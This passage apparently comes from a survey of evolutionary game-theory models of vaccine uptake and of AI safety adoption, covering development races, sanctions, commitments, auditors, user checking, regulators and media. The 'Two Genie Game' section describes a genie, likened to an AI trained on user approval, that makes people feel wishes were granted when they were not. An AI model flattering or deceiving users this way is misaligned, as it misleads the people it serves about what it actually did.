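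With other payoffs the limit cycle is unstable, so small disturbances die out while large ones grow. Liu and colleagues also show that the average share of cooperators over a stable cycle equals the share at the resting point. If the same held for safety practices, cycles would not lower average adoption, but periods of low adoption could still be dangerous.

A long enough delay would sustain the swings in the alarm example. A curved copying rule would not, because Δ in that example depends only on alarm and the friction remains. If alarm responded to the adoption share from a little over 4 time units earlier, the swings would stop shrinking, and with a longer delay they would grow. An accident could easily take four quarters to come to light, be investigated and reach the public.

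### Vaccination, where the model meets records

Health authorities have counted both vaccinated children and cases of disease for decades, so vaccination offers a way to check this kind of model against real behaviour. Chris Bauch proposed the basic version in 2005. As Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019), in *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model*, set it out, a parent who vaccinates pays the perceived risk of the vaccine, and a parent who does not pays the perceived risk from infection, which is proportional to the share of people currently infected, I. Parents copy one another in proportion to the difference, which gives

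dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(ωI − 1)

where x is the share of parents who vaccinate, κ is the speed of copying, and ω measures how strongly parents react to infection relative to the perceived risk of the vaccine. With ω = 1,000, for example, coverage rises whenever more than one person in 1,000 is infected. A standard epidemic model determines I: people are born susceptible unless vaccinated, catch the disease from others, and recover with immunity.

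Infection has the same role here as alarm had above. With no infection the bracket is −1, so vaccination loses support as soon as it has succeeded. Voluntary vaccination therefore cannot eliminate a disease in this model. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a review, reports that nobody takes up the vaccine if parents care too little about infection relative to the vaccine. It also reports that if they care enough, coverage settles at a partial level when copying is slow but can swing indefinitely when copying is fast.

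Britain had two vaccine scares that could test the idea. Media reports of harm from the pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine began in 1974, and reports linking the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism began in 1998. *A Model for Predicting Time Evolution of Vaccine Uptake* (Bauch, 2005), a conference abstract, fitted the model to data from before the pertussis scare and compared its predictions with what followed. Coverage recovered about three times as slowly as it had fallen. The model correctly predicted that recovery would be slower than the fall, but overestimated the difference, predicting a recovery five times as slow.

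Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, ran a fuller test on records from England and Wales, covering 1971–1988 for pertussis and 1995–2009 for MMR. They wanted to explain why vaccination rates took four or five years to reach their lowest point, even though news coverage was intense from the beginning. Copying could explain the delay, because refusal would have to spread from parent to parent.

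They compared four models. The table gives these in the simplified form from *Statistical physics of vaccination*. L is the number of reported cases, suitably scaled, and ω(t) is now the perceived risk of the vaccine, which changes over time.

| | Parents react to cases | Parents ignore cases |
|---|---|---|
| Parents copy | dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(L − ω(t)) | dx/dt = −κx(1 − x)ω(t) |
| Parents do not copy | x = L − ω(t) | x = 1 − ω(t) |

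Nobody had measured perceived risk during the scares, so Bauch and Bhattacharyya tried five possible shapes for ω(t). The simplest was a sudden jump followed by a steady decline, and the most flexible was a gradual rise, a plateau and a gradual decline. They combined each shape with each of four models and scored the 20 resulting candidates on how closely they matched the coverage data, with a penalty for every adjustable parameter.

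The model with copying and reaction to cases fitted both scares well, and better than the models with only one of the two. Its advantage over the model with copying alone means little, because coverage in that model, in the form shown in the table, can never rise, whereas real coverage recovered. The model with neither mechanism, in which coverage simply mirrors perceived risk, is the more serious competitor. It fitted worse under the four simpler curves, but better in three of four comparisons under the most flexible curve. *Statistical physics of vaccination* reports the model with both mechanisms as the best fit and leaves out this exception.

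Bauch and Bhattacharyya point out that a curve with enough adjustable parameters can match any data, and they don't choose a best model. They conclude only that including copying and reaction to cases improves the fit while adding little or no complexity. That seems fair, but it is disappointing for the question of imitation. A slow decline in coverage could mean that parents copied each other or that each of them gradually grew worried, and we can't tell which from coverage records alone.

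Forecasting was a harder test. Given pertussis data up to 1977, the model predicted later years badly. When data from 1978, the year of the first large epidemic, were added, it predicted coverage and cases fairly well until 1988, including small rises in coverage after outbreaks. For MMR, the forecasts were poor until 2005, when coverage was already clearly recovering. Bauch and Bhattacharyya suggest that measles was so rare for most of that scare that chance determined the number of cases. The fits imply that perceived vaccine risk jumped 27-fold at the start of the pertussis scare and about 4-fold at the start of the MMR scare. The model took the start of each scare as given.

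### Why most parents vaccinate anyway

A more awkward problem for the basic model is that most parents vaccinate even when the disease has almost disappeared. Oraby, Thampi and Bauch (2014), in *The influence of social norms on the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour*, found that the model could match British pertussis records for 1971–1988, but when they fitted it to 1967–2010, it predicted a large epidemic after 2000 that never happened. They also note that such models often predict swings in coverage that are very rare in the data.

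Their remedy was to add social pressure, with each strategy gaining from the number of people who already follow it:

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(I − ω + δ(2x − 1))

Here ω is again the perceived risk of the vaccine, and δ is the strength of the pressure. The new term favours vaccination when more than half of parents vaccinate and refusal when fewer do. Adding it removed the false epidemic and improved the score from −144.14 to −160.32 (lower is better), a large gain for one extra parameter.

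Social pressure gives the free-riding problem a tipping point. When the disease is absent, coverage rises if x is above ½(1 + ω/δ) and falls if it is below. If the pressure is twice as strong as the perceived risk, this threshold is 75%. Full coverage can then last even without infections, but a bad enough scare can push coverage below the threshold, and in some versions of the model it never recovers. With the values that fit the British data, full coverage is the only stable state, but recovery can be slow. In the fitted model, the pertussis scare was still depressing coverage in 2010, some 30 years after perceived risk had returned to normal.

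Perceived risk can also produce two stable states. Liu and Wu (2022), in *Co-evolution of Vaccination Behavior and Perceived Vaccination Risk*, assume that a vaccine looks safer the more people take it. In their main example, coverage of the same vaccine settles at about 68% if people come to see it as safe and 59% if they come to see it as risky. The disease persists in both states. Liu and Wu did not fit the model to records, so their result shows only that a free-riding problem can turn into a stag hunt if beliefs follow behaviour. Beliefs about a safety check would follow behaviour in the same way if the check seemed excessive while few companies ran it and ordinary once most did.

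### From parents to AI developers

Developers can free-ride, as parents do in the vaccination models, wherever one developer's precautions protect others, as with the shared software components. But a vaccine mainly protects whoever takes it, and these models usually assume that it does so perfectly. A developer that tests thoroughly can still lose customers when a careless rival causes an accident that discredits the whole industry. Developers may therefore gain less from their own precautions than parents gain from vaccinating their children, which would put some AI practices closer to the case in which safety dies out.

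Alarm fades with AI too, because a long period without incidents makes any precaution look unnecessary, whether or not the precaution prevented them. But AI developers and users have much less evidence of the risk than parents do. Doctors report cases of whooping cough, and in an epidemic there are enough cases for parents to judge roughly how much danger their children are in. Nobody keeps a comparable count of AI failures, and the severe ones are rare. In this respect AI looks more like measles around 2000, when modellers could learn very little from a handful of chance cases, than like whooping cough in 1978.

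How well the model fits also depends on the number of decision-makers. A smooth curve describes millions of parents reasonably well, but among 20 developers, the starting shares of 0.35 and 0.45 in the audit example differ by only two companies. One merger or new chief executive could move the group across the tipping point. Users of AI systems are closer to parents in number, so equations of this type suit them better than they suit developers.

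Finally, parents faced much the same choice throughout each scare, so Bauch and Bhattacharyya could fit one set of parameter values to well over a decade of data. AI developers are unlikely to face the same choice for that long. A safety practice could become obsolete before a ten-year swing in its use was complete, and its decline would then look like an effect of fading alarm even if obsolescence were the only cause.

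## Models of competing AI developers

A developer that stops to test its model pays for the tests and may also lose the race to its competitors. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary model of such a race, and later models of sanctions, commitments and auditors build on it.

### The race game

Two companies compete to complete W development steps. In each round they split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe company pays c for its precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to complete all the steps wins a prize, B, which the companies share if they finish together. With probability p, a company that is always unsafe suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

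The table gives a company's payoff in one round, before prizes and disasters, when b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Two safe companies each get half the market, worth 2, and spend 1 on precautions, which leaves them 1. An unsafe company that competes with a safe one takes 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of the market and earns 2.4, while the safe company earns 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. Customers in this model pay as much for untested products as for tested ones, so two unsafe companies earn 2 each, more than two safe ones, and the risk of disaster is the only reason to be safe.

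Han and colleagues often set W = 100 and B = 10,000, which makes the prize much larger than market income. They average each company's winnings over the rounds. Two safe companies each earn 50 a round from the prize and 1 from the market. If an unsafe company races a safe one and escapes disaster, it wins the whole prize. The prize is then worth 150 a round because the race ends sooner, and market income brings the total to 152.4. Two unsafe companies share the prize and earn 77 each if they escape disaster. In the next table, a safe company always earns 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one.

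| Disaster risk p | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Better for both companies | Equilibrium | Favoured by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Safe | Either | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Safe | Either | Safe |

In an equilibrium, no company would gain if it alone changed its strategy. At p = 0.6 the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.7 and p = 0.9 it is a stag hunt, in which each company does best by matching its rival.

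### Risk dominance and the two thresholds

In the simulations, 100 companies meet at random and copy each other by the Fermi rule. They explore so rarely that a new strategy takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. As a result, all companies behave alike almost all the time. When there are two equilibria, the long-run result depends on whether a single safe company is more likely to convert an unsafe industry than a single unsafe company is to convert a safe one.

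Either takeover has to pass through every mixture of the two strategies, and each mixture counts equally. The favoured strategy is therefore the one that is ahead on average across all mixtures, which is the risk-dominant one. Safety is risk-dominant if

(safe against safe) + (safe against unsafe) > (unsafe against safe) + (unsafe against unsafe)

At p = 0.7 the left side is 51.6 and the right side is 68.8, so unsafe development is risk-dominant even though two safe companies would earn more than twice as much as two unsafe ones.

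For a large, near prize the market payoffs are negligible, and the thresholds take two lines. Let half the prize, per round of a safe race, count as 1. Two safe companies earn 1 each, a safe company earns nothing against an unsafe one, an unsafe company earns 2s(1 − p) against a safe one, and two unsafe companies earn s(1 − p) each. The companies do better if all are safe when 1 > s(1 − p), which means

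p > 1 − 1/s

Safety is risk-dominant when 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, companies earn more when all are unsafe, and copying leads them to develop unsafely. Between 0.33 and 0.78, in the dilemma zone, they would earn more if all were safe, but copying still favours unsafe development. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, they earn more when all are safe, and copying favours safe development. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should enforce safety only in the dilemma zone.

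The same payoffs give another threshold, which shows where the prediction depends on copying. In an all-safe industry, no company gains by cutting corners alone if 1 > 2s(1 − p), so universal safety is an equilibrium when p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Below 0.67, companies that calculated their best move would be unsafe too, so copying adds nothing to the prediction. Above it, equilibrium analysis allows both safe and unsafe outcomes, and the threshold at 0.78 comes from copying with rare exploration.

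Even then, an industry can stay in the less favoured state for a long time. At p = 0.9 the tipping point is at about 17% safe companies, so a lone safe company starts at a disadvantage. With 100 companies and an intensity of selection of 0.1, which Han and colleagues use, it converts an unsafe industry about once in 6,600 attempts, compared with about once in 11 when there are 10 companies. The model's long-run result is therefore more relevant to a handful of developers than to a market with many, where the starting point could matter for decades.

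### More rivals, retaliation and harm to outsiders

Adding competitors makes the dilemma worse. With five companies in each race, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94 while the lower one stays at 0.33, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe company, which then takes the prize.

Han and colleagues include a conditional company that starts safe and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round. Such reciprocity often sustains cooperation in repeated social dilemmas, but it does not help when the prize can be won soon. The unsafe rival is already ahead after one round and wins the entire prize, so including the conditional company does not change the thresholds.

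They also do not move when a disaster destroys the safe rival's earnings along with the unsafe company's, because a safe company facing an unsafe rival has almost no earnings to lose.

Han and colleagues define social welfare as the companies' average payoff, which leaves out losses to the public. If each disaster also causes the public a loss ten times what a company earns in an all-safe race, counting that loss lowers the first threshold from 0.33 to about 0.04. The second stays at 0.78 because the companies do not bear the loss. Nearly all of the innovation zone then becomes part of the dilemma zone, which removes the argument for leaving unsafe developers alone at moderate risk.

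### When the prize is far away

If the race takes a million steps, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the market payoffs determine the outcome, and monitoring matters more than it did while speed matters less. With no monitoring, two unsafe companies earn 2(1 − p) each and two safe ones earn 1 each, so the companies do better unsafe when p is below 0.5. But conditional companies are risk-dominant against unsafe ones when p is above 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, copying therefore favours safety even though the companies would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking needs encouragement in this range.

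That conclusion depends partly on a questionable payoff. A conditional company that meets an unsafe rival behaves unsafely from the second round on, but the formula deducts nothing from its earnings for disasters. If it bore the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise to 0.5 and the gap would disappear. Han and colleagues also get 0.5 when they assume that a disaster wipes out both competitors.

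Monitoring alone can also produce the gap. If inspectors catch each unsafe company half the time, and a caught company loses that round's earnings, always-safe companies become risk-dominant at every level of disaster risk. Yet when p is below 0.33, the companies would still earn more on average if they were all unsafe. This comparison again covers only the companies' own earnings, and a government that also considered other people's welfare might welcome the result.

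### Sanctions and rewards between companies

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models companies that can slow each other down or speed each other up. A punishing company develops safely and, if its rival was unsafe in the last round, gives up some of its own speed to slow the rival. It might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to share research with it. A rewarding company also develops safely, and gives up some of its own speed to speed up other safe companies.

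Punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. If each loses 1.5 in speed, both stop and neither wins the prize. Because punishers still win prizes when they meet each other, they then become risk-dominant against unsafe companies throughout the dilemma zone, but not below it.

Punishment can leave companies worse off when it slows the punisher slightly and the unsafe rival a lot. Suppose it lowers the punisher's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and the rival's by 1, to 0.5. The punisher then wins the race, and copying can spread punishment even when the disaster risk is only 0.1. At that risk, companies would earn an average of 69 each if all were unsafe and 51 if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, meaning that companies follow precautions that harm the companies themselves more than they benefit them.

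Rewards don't have this side effect. They lower the risk at which a rewarding company becomes risk-dominant against an unsafe one to

1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s)

If a company loses 1.5 in speed to give its partner 3, this threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But a safe company that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that gives help, so rewarders remain rare. The population moves in a cycle in which safe companies that give no help lose ground to unsafe ones, rewarders displace the unsafe ones, and safe companies that take help without giving any displace the rewarders. In the innovation zone, this cycle stops at unsafe development, so rewards do not over-regulate. In most of the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe development at least as well as rewards do. Rewards do better only when the giver loses a lot of speed and the recipient gains much more. Han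 and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high.

Both rewards and punishment depend heavily on companies copying each other's strategies. Equilibrium analysis would eliminate the rewarding strategy, because a company never does better by giving help than by withholding it. A company that thought ahead might also refuse to punish. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 0.6 a round if it carries on and loses 1 if it punishes by bringing both companies to a standstill, so the rival could reasonably doubt the threat. A company that copies a whole strategy carries out the punishment without reconsidering it.

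### Commitments with penalties for breach

Over-regulation arises because punishers sanction every unsafe company, regardless of the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that decide beforehand whether to promise to act safely. A commitment takes effect only if both competitors agree to it, and only a company that breaks its commitment can be punished.

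Each company follows one of five strategies. Two kinds of company refuse to commit, and of these, one always develops safely and the other is openly unsafe. A third kind commits and then cheats. The last two kinds commit and keep their word, but develop unsafely if the rival will not commit. Only one of these two punishes companies that cheat.

This last feature matters most. At a disaster risk of 0.6, two committed companies earn 51 each, minus the small cost of making the agreement. If either refuses, both race unsafely and earn 30.8 each, so an honest company loses nothing by offering to commit and gains if its rival accepts. At a risk of 0.1, committed companies still earn 51 each but uncommitted ones earn 69.3, so refusing is better. If cheating is unprofitable and the agreement costs almost nothing, committing becomes the better choice above a risk of 0.33, exactly the point above which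 the companies earn more when both are safe than when both race.

This result depends less on copying than any other from the race models, because companies that calculated would make the same choice as companies that copied. It is also the most useful result if penalties are credible. Nobody has to estimate the risk for the companies, since they refuse to commit when the risk is low enough that moving fast is worthwhile.

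Enforcement is the weak point. At a risk of 0.6, an unpunished cheat earns 61 instead of 51, and in the simulations some cheats survive when punishment is inefficient. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead of the rival, with similar results. Han and colleagues assume that it recognises a breach when one occurs. Also, what the two companies agree on is their joint profit, so a pair that happily refuses to commit at a risk of 0.1 may be imposing that risk on people who had no part in the decision. (Whether the promises of real developers carry penalties of this kind is a factual matter that no model can settle.)

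### Paying the auditors

Governments could also rely on private auditors, but they may not be able to tell a good auditor from a bad one. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) adds a population of auditors to the race. A thorough auditor detects 60% of unsafe companies and, without public money, loses 1 per company. A cheap auditor detects none and breaks even. Companies see which kind they face, and some follow a new conditional strategy of developing safely only under a thorough auditor.

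The obvious way to pay auditors is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. The alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. The table shows what auditors earn when the payment is 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Thorough auditor, bounty | Cheap auditor, bounty | Thorough auditor, withdrawable payment | Cheap auditor, withdrawable payment |
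|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails because thorough auditors deter the behaviour they are paid to catch. A larger bounty would attract thorough auditors while unsafe companies were common, but once companies adapted, there would be nobody to catch and auditors would stop investing. With the withdrawable payment, a thorough auditor earns more than a less thorough one when companies adapt to the auditor they face.

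Bova et al. show that copying and equilibrium analysis agree for bounties. They reason backwards from the companies' best responses to the auditors' best choice and find that auditors should be cheap, and the simulated auditors do become cheap. For the withdrawable payment, the same reasoning predicts thorough auditors wherever they would deter unsafe companies, but copying only partly produces this outcome. Once every auditor is thorough, a company that is always safe earns the same as one that is safe only when watched, so the population can drift from one to the other. A cheap auditor then earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe companies return. This cycle results from copying, and it looks realistic, since a long quiet period could easily lead a real auditor to cut costs.

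A payment of more than about 2.8 would make thorough auditing worthwhile even when all companies were unsafe, but it would also spread auditing to low-risk cases. The scheme also needs a government that finds out about missed failures. Bova et al. report that the benefits are weaker with about 10 AI companies than with 50, which is a concern because few companies build the most capable systems.

### Norms that need enough followers

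In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) leave out the race and ask why voluntary ethics guidelines might fail. They cite a survey that found 84 sets of AI ethics principles, none binding. In their model, a population of 100 divides at random into groups, which might be laboratories or university departments. A member who follows the norm gives up a fraction c of its resources. If enough members of a group follow it, everyone in the group is safe. Otherwise, each member loses a fraction m with probability r, so the expected loss is rm. Members who ignore the norm are protected equally without giving up c.

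Group size matters because a member's choice affects the result only if the group would otherwise fall exactly one follower short. The payoff advantage is therefore

Δ = rm × (chance of being the decisive follower) − c

In one example, half of each group must follow the norm, following it has a cost of c = 0.1, and a member whose choice decides whether the group reaches half gains rm = 0.5. In groups of 4, the norm spreads once about 8% of the population follows it, and adoption then settles near 69%. In groups of 20, the chance of being decisive never exceeds 18%, so the expected gain is at most 0.09, which is less than the cost, and the norm dies out from any starting point.

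Equilibrium analysis gives the same thresholds, because Δ here equals what a member would gain by switching. Modeling copying also shows how much time the population spends near each stable state. In some of LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, a mixed state with many followers is stable, but the population spends most of its time with hardly any followers.

They draw five lessons: keep the cost low, work in small groups, make participation voluntary, estimate the risks accurately, and avoid bundling many demands into one proposal. The support for these lessons is uneven. The effects of cost, perceived risk and group size hold across the whole range of payoffs they consider. The case for voluntary participation depends on a separate argument that willing members would seek each other out, but in the simulations members meet at random.

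The advice on small groups assumes that a group that meets its own threshold is protected, whatever other groups do. This fits a laboratory that wants to avoid its own scandals, but it fits much less well if one careless laboratory can cause harm everywhere, because every laboratory in the world is then effectively in the same group.

### A careful system against a pleasing one

Users can also spread safety by choosing a careful AI system over a more agreeable one. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) imagines a village with two genies. The first tries to make villagers feel that their wishes have come true, whether or not they have. This is an extreme version of an AI system trained on users' approval. The second asks questions, suggests changes and sometimes refuses, choosing whichever response it scores as least harmful. Villagers compare experiences and switch genies by the Fermi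 rule.

At first the careful genie looks slow and unhelpful, while the other gets credit for wishes it has not fulfilled. As more villagers use the careful genie, more of them learn what each genie really does. The careful genie's payoff advantage therefore rises with its share of users, which creates a tipping point. Lewis-Sandy shows that the careful genie can have the advantage even when it is somewhat less useful to the individual, but only if talk among villagers corrects the other genie's exaggerations by much more than people underrate the careful one.

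The community must be neither too small nor too large. If the tipping point is at a share X* below one half, the careful genie is sure of the long-run advantage only if the community has more than 1/(½ − X*) members. This threshold is 10 members for X* = 0.4 and 20 for X* = 0.45. But a large community may never switch, because the chance that a lone user converts the rest falls exponentially with size, and the community's resources run out before that happens. Size means the number of independently informed users, so a million people who repeat the same reviews may count as only a few.

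A genie can win users without preventing harm. The careful genie might weigh dishonesty heavily and greed hardly at all, and so grant greedy requests that harm others much later. Users would still adopt it if it were useful enough to them. Once everyone had adopted it, there would be no users of other genies left to compare with, so copying would stop.

The tipping point would also appear in an equilibrium analysis, as the share at which a user is indifferent between the two systems. The size window depends on copying and rare experiments. The lock-in also depends on them, at least partly, because a user who could foresee the later damage might leave without waiting for somebody else's example. Lewis-Sandy had a computer check much of the mathematics, so errors in the proofs are unlikely. The check does not cover the assumptions, and it is a strong assumption that users eventually recognise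 an unfulfilled wish when they cannot evaluate the work themselves.

### Unmeasured parameters

All these models share a weakness, which is that nobody has measured their parameters. There is no agreed figure for how much time a developer saves by skipping tests, let alone for the probability of disaster. Han and colleagues accept this, but argue that a model has to stand in for data because a new technology's effects are hard to predict until it is in wide use. LaCroix and Mohseni also accept it. They say they want qualitative results, such as whether cooperation tends to succeed, and describe their conclusions as tentative hypotheses that need evidence and experiments.

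This reply works for claims about direction, but less well for advice that depends on the zone. More competitors widen the dilemma zone whatever the speed advantage, and a less burdensome norm is always easier to spread. But the dilemma zone calls for restraining developers, while the innovation zone calls for leaving them alone, and the choice can depend on the size of the speed advantage. With a disaster risk of 0.5, an industry is in the dilemma zone if unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but in the innovation zone if they are three times as fast.

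Better measurements would still not show whether developers copy each other, because in a race for a large prize that can be won soon, developers that copy and developers that calculate their best option both cut corners on safety at any risk below 0.67. The models assume that identical companies meet at random, see each other's payoffs and copy each other. Other researchers have relaxed the assumption of random meetings by placing the race on networks, or have had people play it in the laboratory.

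Imitation also depends on repeated races. The simulated companies watch many races end and adopt the winners' strategies, but a prize that puts one developer permanently ahead can be won only once. Bova et al. point out that AI has many applications, so companies can carry lessons from one market to the next. That is plausible for ordinary products, but in a single decisive race developers would have no earlier winner to imitate and would have to rely on foresight or on habits formed when the stakes were lower.

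## Models that include users, regulators and the media

In the race game, customers pay as much for an untested product as for a tested one. Real customers can refuse a product or look closely at what it does, and either response changes what developers earn, so modellers add a second population, users, who copy each other as developers do.

### Two populations that react to each other

Developers copy only developers and users copy only users, but each group's payoffs depend on what the other group does. Let x be the share of developers that develop safely and y the share of users who check the products they use. Each share follows its own replicator equation:

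dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ(y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)G(x)

Δ is still developers' payoff advantage from safety, but it now depends on y. G is users' payoff advantage from checking, and it depends on x.

Suppose Δ = 3.51y − 0.4 and G = 0.72(1 − x) − k, where k is the cost of checking. These numbers come from a simplified version of the model described next. Safety then spreads when more than 11% of users check. If k is 0.1, checking spreads when more than 14% of developers are unsafe. The shares of safe developers and of users who check never settle. Once nearly all developers are safe, users who skip the checks do better than those who check, and others copy them. Developers can then abandon safety practices without losing customers, and unsafe development spreads until checking is worth its cost again.

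The share of developers who are unsafe averages 14% over a full cycle. This average depends only on the users' payoffs, and it rises to 69% if checking becomes five times as costly. Raising the fine for unsafe developers from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves it at 14%, because users respond by checking less. The average share of users who check falls from 11% to 3%. The cycle ends only if the fine is larger than the cost of safety, which is 0.5 in this example.

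### Trust as reduced checking

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models trust as a way to save effort, whereas many other models treat trusting an AI system as the same thing as using it. A trusting player checks its partner every round at first, then only occasionally after enough good rounds. An observer can therefore measure trust by counting checks.

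*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to users and developers who meet for ten rounds. Each developer is either safe or unsafe in all ten rounds. Safety costs a developer c = 0.5 per round, and an unsafe developer incurs a penalty, v, whenever somebody uses its product. Users have five strategies. The table gives average payoffs per round when v = 0.1.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Unsafe developer's payoff |
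|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round | 4 − k | −0.08 − k | 0.39 |
| Check less after three good rounds | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k | 0.39 |
| Check less after three bad rounds | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k | 0.39 |

A safe developer earns 3.5 from anyone who uses its product and loses 0.5 on anyone who doesn't. If users check and find that a product is unsafe, they stop using it after one round of the ten, so they suffer a tenth of the harm and the developer gets a tenth of the income. After three consecutive rounds with the same outcome, the last two strategies check with probability 1/4, so they average 4.75 checks in ten rounds.

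Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run states. Which ones can occur depends on whether an unsafe product still has some value to the user and whether the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

| | Penalty below cost of safety | Penalty above cost of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe product still useful | Everyone uses unsafe products | Everyone uses safe products |
| Unsafe product harmful | Nobody uses the products, which are unsafe | Either everyone uses safe products, or nobody uses the products, which are unsafe |

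The penalty v has to exceed the cost of safety c because users stop checking once all developers are safe. At that point, a user who never checks gets a payoff of 4 and every other user gets less, so imitation leads to a population of users who never check. An unsafe developer then saves c and incurs v, so developers abandon safety if v is smaller than c.

In the bottom right cell, the bad state is also stable, even with a sufficient penalty, because a safe developer spends 0.5 and sells nothing when nobody uses AI products. This state is easier to leave when checking costs little. Under the payoffs in the first table, using AI products without checking is better than staying away only if at least 17% of developers are safe. For a user who checks less after bad results, the threshold is 3% when a check costs 0.1 and 16% when it costs 1, so checking hardly helps at the higher cost.

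### Copying compared with learning

The simulations start with all strategies equally common and use a penalty of 0.1, well below the cost of safety, so only checking can keep developers behaving safely. At a checking cost of 0.1, developers quickly adopt safe behavior. At 0.5, safety rises and collapses in cycles. At 1, it collapses permanently and users leave.

The payoffs explain the difference. When checking costs 0.1, some form of it beats blind use once 7% of developers are unsafe, so users react early. This threshold rises to 51% at a cost of 0.5 and 80% at a cost of 1. At a cost of 1, users do better not using the products at all once more than 84% of developers are unsafe, so they go almost directly from blind use to no use. The good result at 0.1 may not last, because blind users still earn slightly more than checkers when developers are safe, and nothing in the model stops blind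 use from slowly spreading.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned from their own results. Each estimated every strategy's payoff, moved that estimate 5% of the way toward each new result, and picked the strategy with the highest estimate 99% of the time and a random one 1% of the time. With these settings, safety persisted at a checking cost of 1, weakened at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. When 10% of choices were random, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. When estimates moved 20% of the way and only 0.1% of choices were random, safety collapsed at a cost of 1, as it had with copying.

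In these simulations only the learners explored, so their results don't establish that learning from experience protects safety better than copying does. If 10% of choices are random and three of the five strategies involve checking, random choice alone keeps about 6% of users checking, roughly half of the 11% that would make safety worthwhile. Bashir and colleagues attribute the more robust result under learning to several user strategies surviving side by side. A fair comparison would give copiers the same amount of exploration.

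The model also leaves out an obvious way to abuse trust, in which a developer tests thoroughly until its customers trust it and then stops. Each developer in the model is safe in all ten rounds or in none, so a user who becomes less watchful after three good rounds never misses unsafe behaviour.

### Users who judge the regulator

The penalty in *Trust or Check?* arrives automatically. In practice somebody has to investigate and impose it, and Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, treat regulators as a third population that copies whatever pays. Regulators receive funding of 4 when a user adopts an AI product, and enforcing the rules costs them 0.5. The penalty for an unsafe developer is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, so safety pays when

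1.5 × (share of users who adopt) × (share of regulators who enforce) > 0.5

In the basic version of the model, enforcement dies out however large the penalty is, because a regulator that doesn't enforce gets the same funding as one that does and avoids the expense.

Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. This reward, like the bounty for auditors, ends once developers are safe. If everyone uses AI and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, enforcement and safety rise and fall in a cycle, with a third of developers unsafe on average. If unsafe products harm users, nobody adopts AI.

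The second remedy relies on discerning users, who adopt a product only if its regulator has a record of enforcing the rules. A lax regulator now loses its funding. Full adoption with safe products and active regulators is stable if two conditions hold:

penalty > cost of safety

regulator's funding > cost of enforcement

With funding of 4, this works when enforcement costs 0.5 and fails when it costs 5. In the second case, discerning users can even make matters worse, because they give up a product that would have been useful even if unsafe when no regulator can afford to vouch for it.

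The result matters because users can influence developers without inspecting any product, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that regulators depend on income from adoption. That may fit private audit firms, but a public agency with a fixed budget would lose nothing if users didn't adopt. The second is that users either judge the regulator or never adopt, since this version leaves out blind adoption. If users could adopt blindly, blind adopters would earn exactly as much as discerning ones once every regulator enforced the rules, and the population could drift toward blind trust. If judging regulators took any effort, blind adopters would earn more, as they do in *Trust or Check?*.

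### The media as a soft regulator

In May 2024, Google's AI search feature advised users to add glue to pizza sauce. The story spread through social media and then the press, and Google adjusted the feature. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a model with no regulator, in which bad publicity is the only sanction.

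Users can always adopt a product, never adopt it, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media investigate developers and judge them correctly with probability q, but following them costs the user something. Bad media are free and toss a coin. A developer earns b from each user who adopts its product and pays c for safety. Good media recommend a safe developer with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, and the other users treat both developers alike. Safety therefore pays when

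(2q − 1) × b × (share of users who follow good media) > c

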